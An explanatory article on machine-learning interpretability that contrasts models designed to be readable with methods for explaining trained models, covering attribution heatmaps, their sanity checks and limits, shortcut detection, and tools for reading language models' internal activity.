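# Building interpretability into training versus explaining models after training

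## What is the difference between building interpretability in and explaining a model afterwards?

A training procedure adjusts a machine-learning model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels that people gave to a set of examples. Nobody writes the rule that an image classifier, for instance, uses to tell a horse from a car. Engineers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Some researchers constrain the model or its training so that a person can read the reasons for an output from the model itself. Others train an ordinary model first and then apply separate methods to explain it.

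The standard example of why this matters is a classifier that learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs, and recognised horses very well. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed which pixels had contributed most to the answer "horse". For many pictures, these pixels were in the lower left corner, where about one horse photograph in five had a source tag, a line of text giving the picture's origin. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The collection's pictures came from Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the benchmark's organisers nor its users noticed the watermarks for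 years. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

Someone explaining a model after training would do roughly what Lapuschkin and colleagues did: compute a map of the influential pixels, notice the source tag, crop the tags out of the pictures and train again. Building interpretability in would mean designing a model that has to reach "horse" through parts a person can name, such as a mane, hooves or a rider. A source tag is not one of those parts, although a badly trained mane detector might still respond to one. A middle course keeps the ordinary classifier but uses explanations during training. A person inspects the map while the model is still learning and marks the corner with the tag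 as irrelevant, and the training procedure then penalises reliance on it.

### The terms

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose parameters and computation a person cannot read directly as reasons for its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to formulas that a company keeps secret. Secrecy is a different problem, because a secret formula may be simple, and a large neural network remains unreadable even if every parameter is published. Opacity also depends partly on how well people have learned to study models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, dispute the usual view that a network's individual neurons (its small computing units) are too tangled to study directly.

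An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output. It concerns the model and not the world: "the classifier answered 'horse' because of the tag" is a good explanation and teaches nobody anything about horses. Many explanations take the form of an attribution, a score for each part of the input that gives its contribution to the output. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a loan request, where the attribution lists how much the applicant's job, salary and age each counted. For a photograph the parts are pixels, and a program can colour the picture by score, which gives a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that divides the model's output among the pixels, so that

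$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for picture $x$ and $R_p$ is the share credited to pixel $p$.

Attributions can also score concepts, which are properties that people have a name for, such as "striped" or "has a rider". When a heatmap shows a bright corner, the viewer still has to work out that the tag was the reason. A concept attribution would identify the tag directly, but only if someone had included "source tag" among the concepts.

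The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people want the model to use. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts, because the test pictures usually come from the same place as the training pictures and carry the same tags.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that was not trained to provide one. Built-in interpretability (also called "intrinsic", "inherent" or "ante-hoc") means that the model computes its output using the parts shown as the explanation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a test for this in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, which is that changing such a part should change the output. A rule in a list of rules passes this test, but a heatmap fails because editing it has no effect on the classifier.

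How would anyone obtain such a model? Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, L(f) + C \, P(f) \,\big]$$

subject to an interpretability constraint on $f$. Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration. The loss $L(f)$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is, on average, over the training examples. The interpretability penalty $P(f)$ grows as the model becomes harder to read, e.g. with the number of rules in it, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for readability. The constraint excludes some models altogether, for instance everything that is not a decision tree.

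What counts as a readable model depends on the kind of data it uses. A model that uses only four facts about a person is easy to follow, but one that classified photographs from four pixels would make no sense. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. They generally prefer full interpretability for tables of meaningful facts. For photographs, they recommend neural networks whose intermediate steps people can inspect visually.

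### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation should let its reader predict what happens when the parts it names change.

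Suppose a second program, trained on human-written explanations, writes captions for the horse classifier's decisions. It produces "horse, because of the mane and the four legs". This explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful for the tagged pictures, because removing the tag weakens the classifier's answer even though the mane and legs are still there. The heatmap with the bright corner is faithful, although it looks like a malfunction.

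An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a person released from jail will be arrested again. Both facts correlate with race in the available data, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would yield the explanation that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is black, even though the first model does not use race. A judge who relied on that explanation would be misinformed on a point with legal consequences.

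People also can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Helpfulness to users is also poor evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would make better decisions with this system because the implausible highlights would make them distrust the wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

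Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words or pixels that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will nearly always fail on some input.

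Many language models use attention weights, numbers that set how much each word of a text contributes at a given step. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on it. The weights are part of the computation, but a large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean what a reader would take it to mean. A design that passes Gao and colleagues' test may therefore still mislead.

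### Where the explanation comes from, and when people use it

The phrase "built in or afterwards" combines two questions. The first is whether the explanation comes from the model's own computation or from an outside method. The second is whether people use the explanation while the model is still learning or only after training ends. There are working examples of all four combinations.

| | Used only after training | Used during training |
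|---|---|---|
| **Outside method** | A heatmap of the finished horse classifier | A person marks the tag on a heatmap, and training continues with a penalty on it |
| **Model's own computation** | A three-rule list for predicting arrests | An email sorter whose word weights the user can edit |

The rule list is Rudin's example. CORELS, an algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns, produced it from criminal records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The explanation is the entire model, and a judge could read it in a few seconds even if nobody had corrected the model during training.

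The email sorter, a research prototype called EluciDebug, does let users correct the model. Teso and colleagues describe it as the proof of concept for the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive learning. EluciDebug separates work messages from personal ones with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that combines the evidence from each word in a message. The user sees how much each word counts towards each category. If "baseball" has the wrong influence, the user changes its weight in the model itself, and the sorter uses the new weight from then on.

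Most interactive training does not work like this. It takes an ordinary opaque network and puts a post-hoc method inside the training loop. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, use the name explanatory interactive learning (XIL) for training in which a person sees the model's explanations and corrects them, and the model learns from the corrections. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the usual form of training with feedback on explanations:

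$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp}}\big(\xi(f, X, Y), \tilde{E}\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pred}}$ penalizes wrong answers, where $f(X)$ is the model's answer to input $X$ and $Y$ is the correct label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Exp}}$ measures the mismatch between the explanation produced by the method $\xi$ and $\tilde{E}$, the explanation a person wants, such as an outline of the horse. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. Training has to calculate how a small change in the parameters would alter the explanation, so the explanation method must be differentiable. Common choices are input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Both work on networks that have no readable parts.

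Like Rudin and colleagues' recipe, this formula adds a term to the loss. Their interpretability penalty favours models that people can read, whereas the explanation term favours models whose heatmaps match what a person wants them to show. A network trained this way may be as opaque as any other, and it may still use the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that training can teach a model to produce plausible explanations while it continues to rely on the wrong features.

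### The main positions

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and its user doesn't know which. Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, citing evidence largely from work with structured records.

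Schramowski and colleagues present their view as an addition to Rudin's. They argue that when a heatmap reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, the person who found the fault should be able to correct the model through its explanation, because discarding the model is wasteful and collecting new data is slow. They expect that watching the explanations change will help users decide how far to trust the model.

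The company Guide Labs also favors built-in interpretability for large language models, and has trained one with a layer of human-readable concepts inside it. Gao and colleagues review a wider range of such designs. They argue that interpretable models, which used to be too weak for complex language tasks, need not stay that way.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both develop large language models, have teams that mostly study models after training. Much of their work is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Rudin's favourite cases involve a modest number of facts about a person, where a short rule list is a real alternative, but no one has a rule list that can write an essay. Both teams once aimed for a nearly complete account of how a network works, and both have since moved towards whatever helps with a particular safety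 problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind and recommends starting with the simplest methods, then trying more elaborate ones only if those fail. The simple methods include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity) and steering (adding or removing a direction in that activity to change the output). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team is shifting towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new work on describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

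## Can explanations of a trained classifier be trusted?

Most post-hoc attribution methods for classifiers work out how the output would change if the input changed. Some calculate the effect of a very small change to a feature, and others blank out features and run the classifier again. None of them requires retraining, so people can apply them to models that others trained years ago. However, it is hard to know whether the resulting explanation is faithful.

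### How the methods compute a score

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. For a picture $x$ and a class such as "horse", the classifier computes a score $S(x)$, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) writes the attribution as the derivative

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

which has one value per pixel (or per colour channel of a pixel). For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, the model's own weights.

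Gradients mislead where a score has levelled off. Suppose the score is $\min(m, 1)$, where $m$ is the amount of visible mane, and a picture has $m = 2$. A little more or less mane changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 if there were no mane at all. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input $b$, usually a black picture, to the real one. The score for pixel $p$ is

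$$\text{IG}_p = (x_p - b_p)\int_0^1 g_p\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

where $g_p$ is the input gradient for that pixel, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The mane therefore gets $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole score. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the score for the picture and the score for the baseline.

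Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns. The last convolutional layer produces coarse grids $A^k$, each showing where the network detected a certain pattern. For each grid, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages these gradients into one weight $\alpha_k$. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero, giving $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. This coarse map is stretched to the size of the picture, so it shows regions rather than single pixels.

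Removal-based methods use the classifier's outputs instead of its gradients. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the basic score for part $i$ of an input as

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ replaced by something that stands for its absence. Removing one part at a time can miss a lot. If a classifier answers "horse" whenever it detects a mane or hooves, and a picture has both, then removing either one changes nothing and both get a score of zero.

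SHAP solves this problem by averaging over subsets of features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{|T|!\,(p - |T| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, $T$ runs over all subsets that leave out feature $j$, and $v(T)$ is the model's average output when the features in $T$ keep their values and the others take values from the training data. In the horse example, the mane makes a difference only when the hooves are missing, so the mane and the hooves each get half the score. Ten features already have 1,024 subsets. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) sampled 500 subsets for tables with about this many features, and for pictures used the standard software's shortcut, which blocks out groups of pixels together.

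LIME explains a classifier's output for one input by approximating the classifier near that input with a linear model. It makes many altered copies of the input, by adding noise to the numbers in a table or hiding regions of a picture, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits the linear model to these outputs, and the model's weights are the explanation. Like SHAP, LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on models whose parameters are secret.

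### Small changes and missing features

People who look at a heatmap usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent, e.g. whether the classifier would still output "horse" without the source tag. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, such as making the tag slightly lighter. Madsen and colleagues point out that this predicts the effect of removing the tag only if the model is roughly linear over that larger change. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure that, and the user of a finished model may have no way to check it. Madsen and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they work at Guide Labs, which builds models with interpretability built into training, but this argument follows from the definition of a derivative.

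Removing a feature fits the user's question better, but part of a photograph can't simply be left out. The software has to replace it with something, perhaps grey pixels, and a photograph with a grey patch may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The classifier's output then depends partly on the patch itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) demonstrates this with convolutional networks, which gave the wrong class after the researchers masked a small part of a picture, no matter which part. The networks seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of the rest of the picture. LIME explanations computed from such outputs could be inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

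*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with parts removed, and proposes a correction for the difference, called MCal. Madsen and colleagues instead train their model on masked text from the start, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. This requires control over training, which someone explaining a finished classifier doesn't have.

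The choice of filler or baseline also affects the scores. Integrated gradients multiplies by $(x_p - b_p)$, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero, even those that make up a black horse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, traces many reported failures to choices like this that papers left unstated.

Unfamiliar inputs also complicate the testing of explanations. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a new method related to Grad-CAM, explains that researchers can mark where an object is in a picture but not what a classifier relies on. A map can match the marked object and still be unfaithful, because the classifier may rely on the background, which a faithful map would highlight instead. The paper therefore also reports deletion tests, which need no human markings. But these tests delete the highest-scoring pixels, and the resulting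 holes make the pictures unfamiliar to the classifier too.

### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

If a heatmap explains what a classifier has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from output to input, in 17 steps. After each step they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

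Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as more layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its scores, for or against the class, lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible outline to the multiplication by the input, which keeps the picture's shape visible whatever the gradient is.

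In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new pictures, so they had learned no general relation between a digit's shape and its label. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for legitimate ones.

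Later work has disputed the results for particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that plain and guided backpropagation both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the weight test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. A failure is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. The original checks did not include LIME or SHAP.

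In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test modelled on the horse classifier. They trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 cat pictures from 4,800 dog pictures under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third there were no watermarks. The networks trained with the predictive watermark learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being predictive.

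The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmap. On watermarked pictures, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. The difference between training with a watermark that predicted the class and training with one that appeared equally on cats and dogs explained at most 3%.

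Brightness was part of the cause. When the researchers reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers, the pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but the SHAP version and one of the LRP versions now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' earlier explanation, because multiplying by the input tends to give more importance to pixels with larger numbers.

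Some of the importance that the heatmaps assigned to the watermark may have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs. It disturbed these networks rather than giving them a shortcut, and the heatmaps did not distinguish between the two effects. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which had responded to random weights in the 2018 checks. They used a single type of network with default settings, and did not test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two methods that had passed those checks. Even so, the finding matters beyond finished models, since people also use heatmaps to correct models during training.

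Clark and colleagues argue that LRP might have highlighted the source tag for the horse classifier simply because the tag stood out. Lapuschkin and colleagues had some evidence against this. For the same tagged photographs, their heatmaps of a second classifier, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Cropping out the tag weakened the first classifier's answer but left the second's virtually unchanged. The tag stood out equally in both cases, so its prominence can't explain why the heatmaps differed, although the two classifiers were of very different kinds. The cropping and pasting settled the matter, because they tested the first classifier's reliance on the tag without using a heatmap.

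### What an attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some attributions cannot answer questions about a model's behaviour near an input, however carefully someone computes them. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{j} \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

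where $\mu$ is the baseline, either a single input or a distribution such as the training data. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users often cite them as reasons to trust the methods.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and scores an applicant 0.7 and the baseline 0.2. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.5, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is 0.5 whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's value, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher income would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any given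 behaviour near the input and any given attribution value.

The theorem states the consequence in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output does or doesn't react to a watermark. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers under each hypothesis. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

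and a coin flip does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

This result rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as an all-black image normally does. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to include models that behave in any given way near the input and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy this, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it leaves open whether SHAP does better on the networks people actually train.

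Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could reveal if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read heatmaps by region, so the poor image results count less against these methods.

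Their alternative is to query the model directly. For example, one can test whether a classifier reacts to a watermark by changing the watermark many times and looking at the outputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a reaction of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is a lot of computation, but Lapuschkin and colleagues needed far fewer runs because the heatmap had already suggested which part of the image to alter.

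Rankings of features have a different limit. When two features are strongly correlated, such as a loan applicant's income and ratio of debt to income, training the same kind of model twice with different random seeds can produce two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change order between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method can be faithful and also keep the order stable, unless it leaves the pair unranked. The proof is written in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step.

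Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that SHAP's feature rankings were unstable in 68% of them. Each ranking may be right about its own model, so the harm comes from treating it as a fact about the data or the applicant. A lender who tells a rejected applicant that income was the main reason might have given a different reason after retraining the model on the same records. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties, which brings the rate of ranking flips below 1%. However, the averaged scores describe a group of models, not the one that rejected the applicant.

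### Finding a shortcut nobody was looking for

A hospital that buys a classifier won't know in advance which shortcuts it has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation by planting shortcuts such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in training pictures. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. A model counted as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to the associated class, and as clean if it switched fewer than 10%.

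When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged pictures, the heatmaps worked fairly well. They compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their similarity index, 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 counts as high. On the hand X-rays, gradients and integrated gradients scored 0.65 and 0.67. But clean models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.56 and 0.46 against the same ideal map, so a person who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a clean model relied on it. For the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

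They also compared maps from shortcut models and clean models on pictures without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know that tags matter. They conclude that the maps gave no clear warning. The similarity scores are ambiguous, because for most methods they lay between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. So the maps did differ, and whether they would warn a user depends on whether the user would notice the difference.

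In a user study, two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Another saw scores for named concepts, a third saw the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, and a control group saw only the predictions. Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations, which was not low enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the group with concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. The study did not test Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

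Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the heatmaps even if people can't see it. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart by their heatmaps. On models not used in its training, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it had learned from labelled examples of the shortcut it was detecting, which the hospital wouldn't have.

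Comparing many heatmaps at once needs no such labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for all the pictures in a class, used a program to group similar maps, and inspected the groups. The horse pictures fell into four groups, two of which centred on the source tag. To their surprise, they also found that their deep neural network, which had ignored the source tag, recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added to make the pictures square. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and the researchers had missed it when they looked through heatmaps one by one. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

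Recent proposals also look for patterns across a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of several models. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) cuts out the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and has audio-language models describe them. A language model then lists the recurring concepts, and a person checks the list. This check is hard to automate because a lesion and a hospital tag may both predict a diagnosis, and deciding which one the classifier should use requires medical knowledge.

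## What has explaining trained language models achieved?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model's internal activity at that token is a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer works on. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A heatmap over the prompt could show which words affected an answer, but not what the model inferred from them, such as that the user was a child. Researchers who study trained language models therefore mostly try to interpret this internal activity.

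### How researchers read internal activity

The simplest tool is the probe. Researchers run the model on texts they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activity $h$ at one layer, and fit a linear classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training on the labelled texts sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the probe's score into a probability. The model already computes $h$, so a probe adds very little computation, which makes it attractive for monitoring a model in use. For steering, researchers can find a direction by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt.

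Both methods need someone to name the property first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find properties that nobody has named. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activity has numbers, each as a direction, with only a few active at a time. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into feature values $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activity as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective:

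$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature values, so it penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their balance. A common choice is 32 features for every number in the activity, which gives a dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B.

This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so people label the features afterward by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly and describing what those texts have in common. People can't do this for millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write and score the labels.

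Circuit tracing estimates how features combine to produce an output. It often uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs and use sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers then use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. These estimates form an attribution graph for a single prompt. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Researchers can test the middle step by replacing "Texas" with another state and checking whether the answer changes.

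The newest tools translate activity into text. In a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model (the verbaliser $V$) receives a vector and writes a description of it. A second copy (the reconstructor $R$) sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

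$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(h)}\big[\,\|h - R(t)\|_2^2\,\big]$$

where $t$ is the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. Both start from summaries of ordinary texts, which already let the reconstructor account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activity. After training, the figure is 60% to 80%.

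Earlier tools of this kind were trained on questions with known answers. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a model on activity paired with questions and answers about it. An autoencoder doesn't need such answers and may reveal something nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic's Jacobian lens requires less computation. It averages gradients over many positions in a text to obtain one linear map per layer, which reads out the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that gives less weight to noisy gradients.

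A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but not that each sentence is true. The words might not even have their normal meanings, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser produced the name of a chronicle that was not in the text. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often right, and the researchers rely mainly on those.

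Anyone can easily catch these errors by comparing the description with the input, but they can't check a claim about what the model was "thinking" in this way. A fluent sentence is also more likely to seem plausible than a list of feature numbers.

### Information that is present but not used

Probes, SAE features and verbalisers can all reveal information in a model's activity that nothing later in the model depends on, so finding information there doesn't explain the model's answer.

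Goel, Kauvar and Turner give a small example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features active on the prompt looked like features for "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for writing colours as computer codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue.

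They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when given only the texts that activated each feature most, which are the usual basis for labels. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it fed into improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but the result casts doubt on using feature labels to explain a model's answers.

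To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the source tag onto the Ferrari. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by editing descriptions of the model's activity. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's description of the activity at the line break suggested that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

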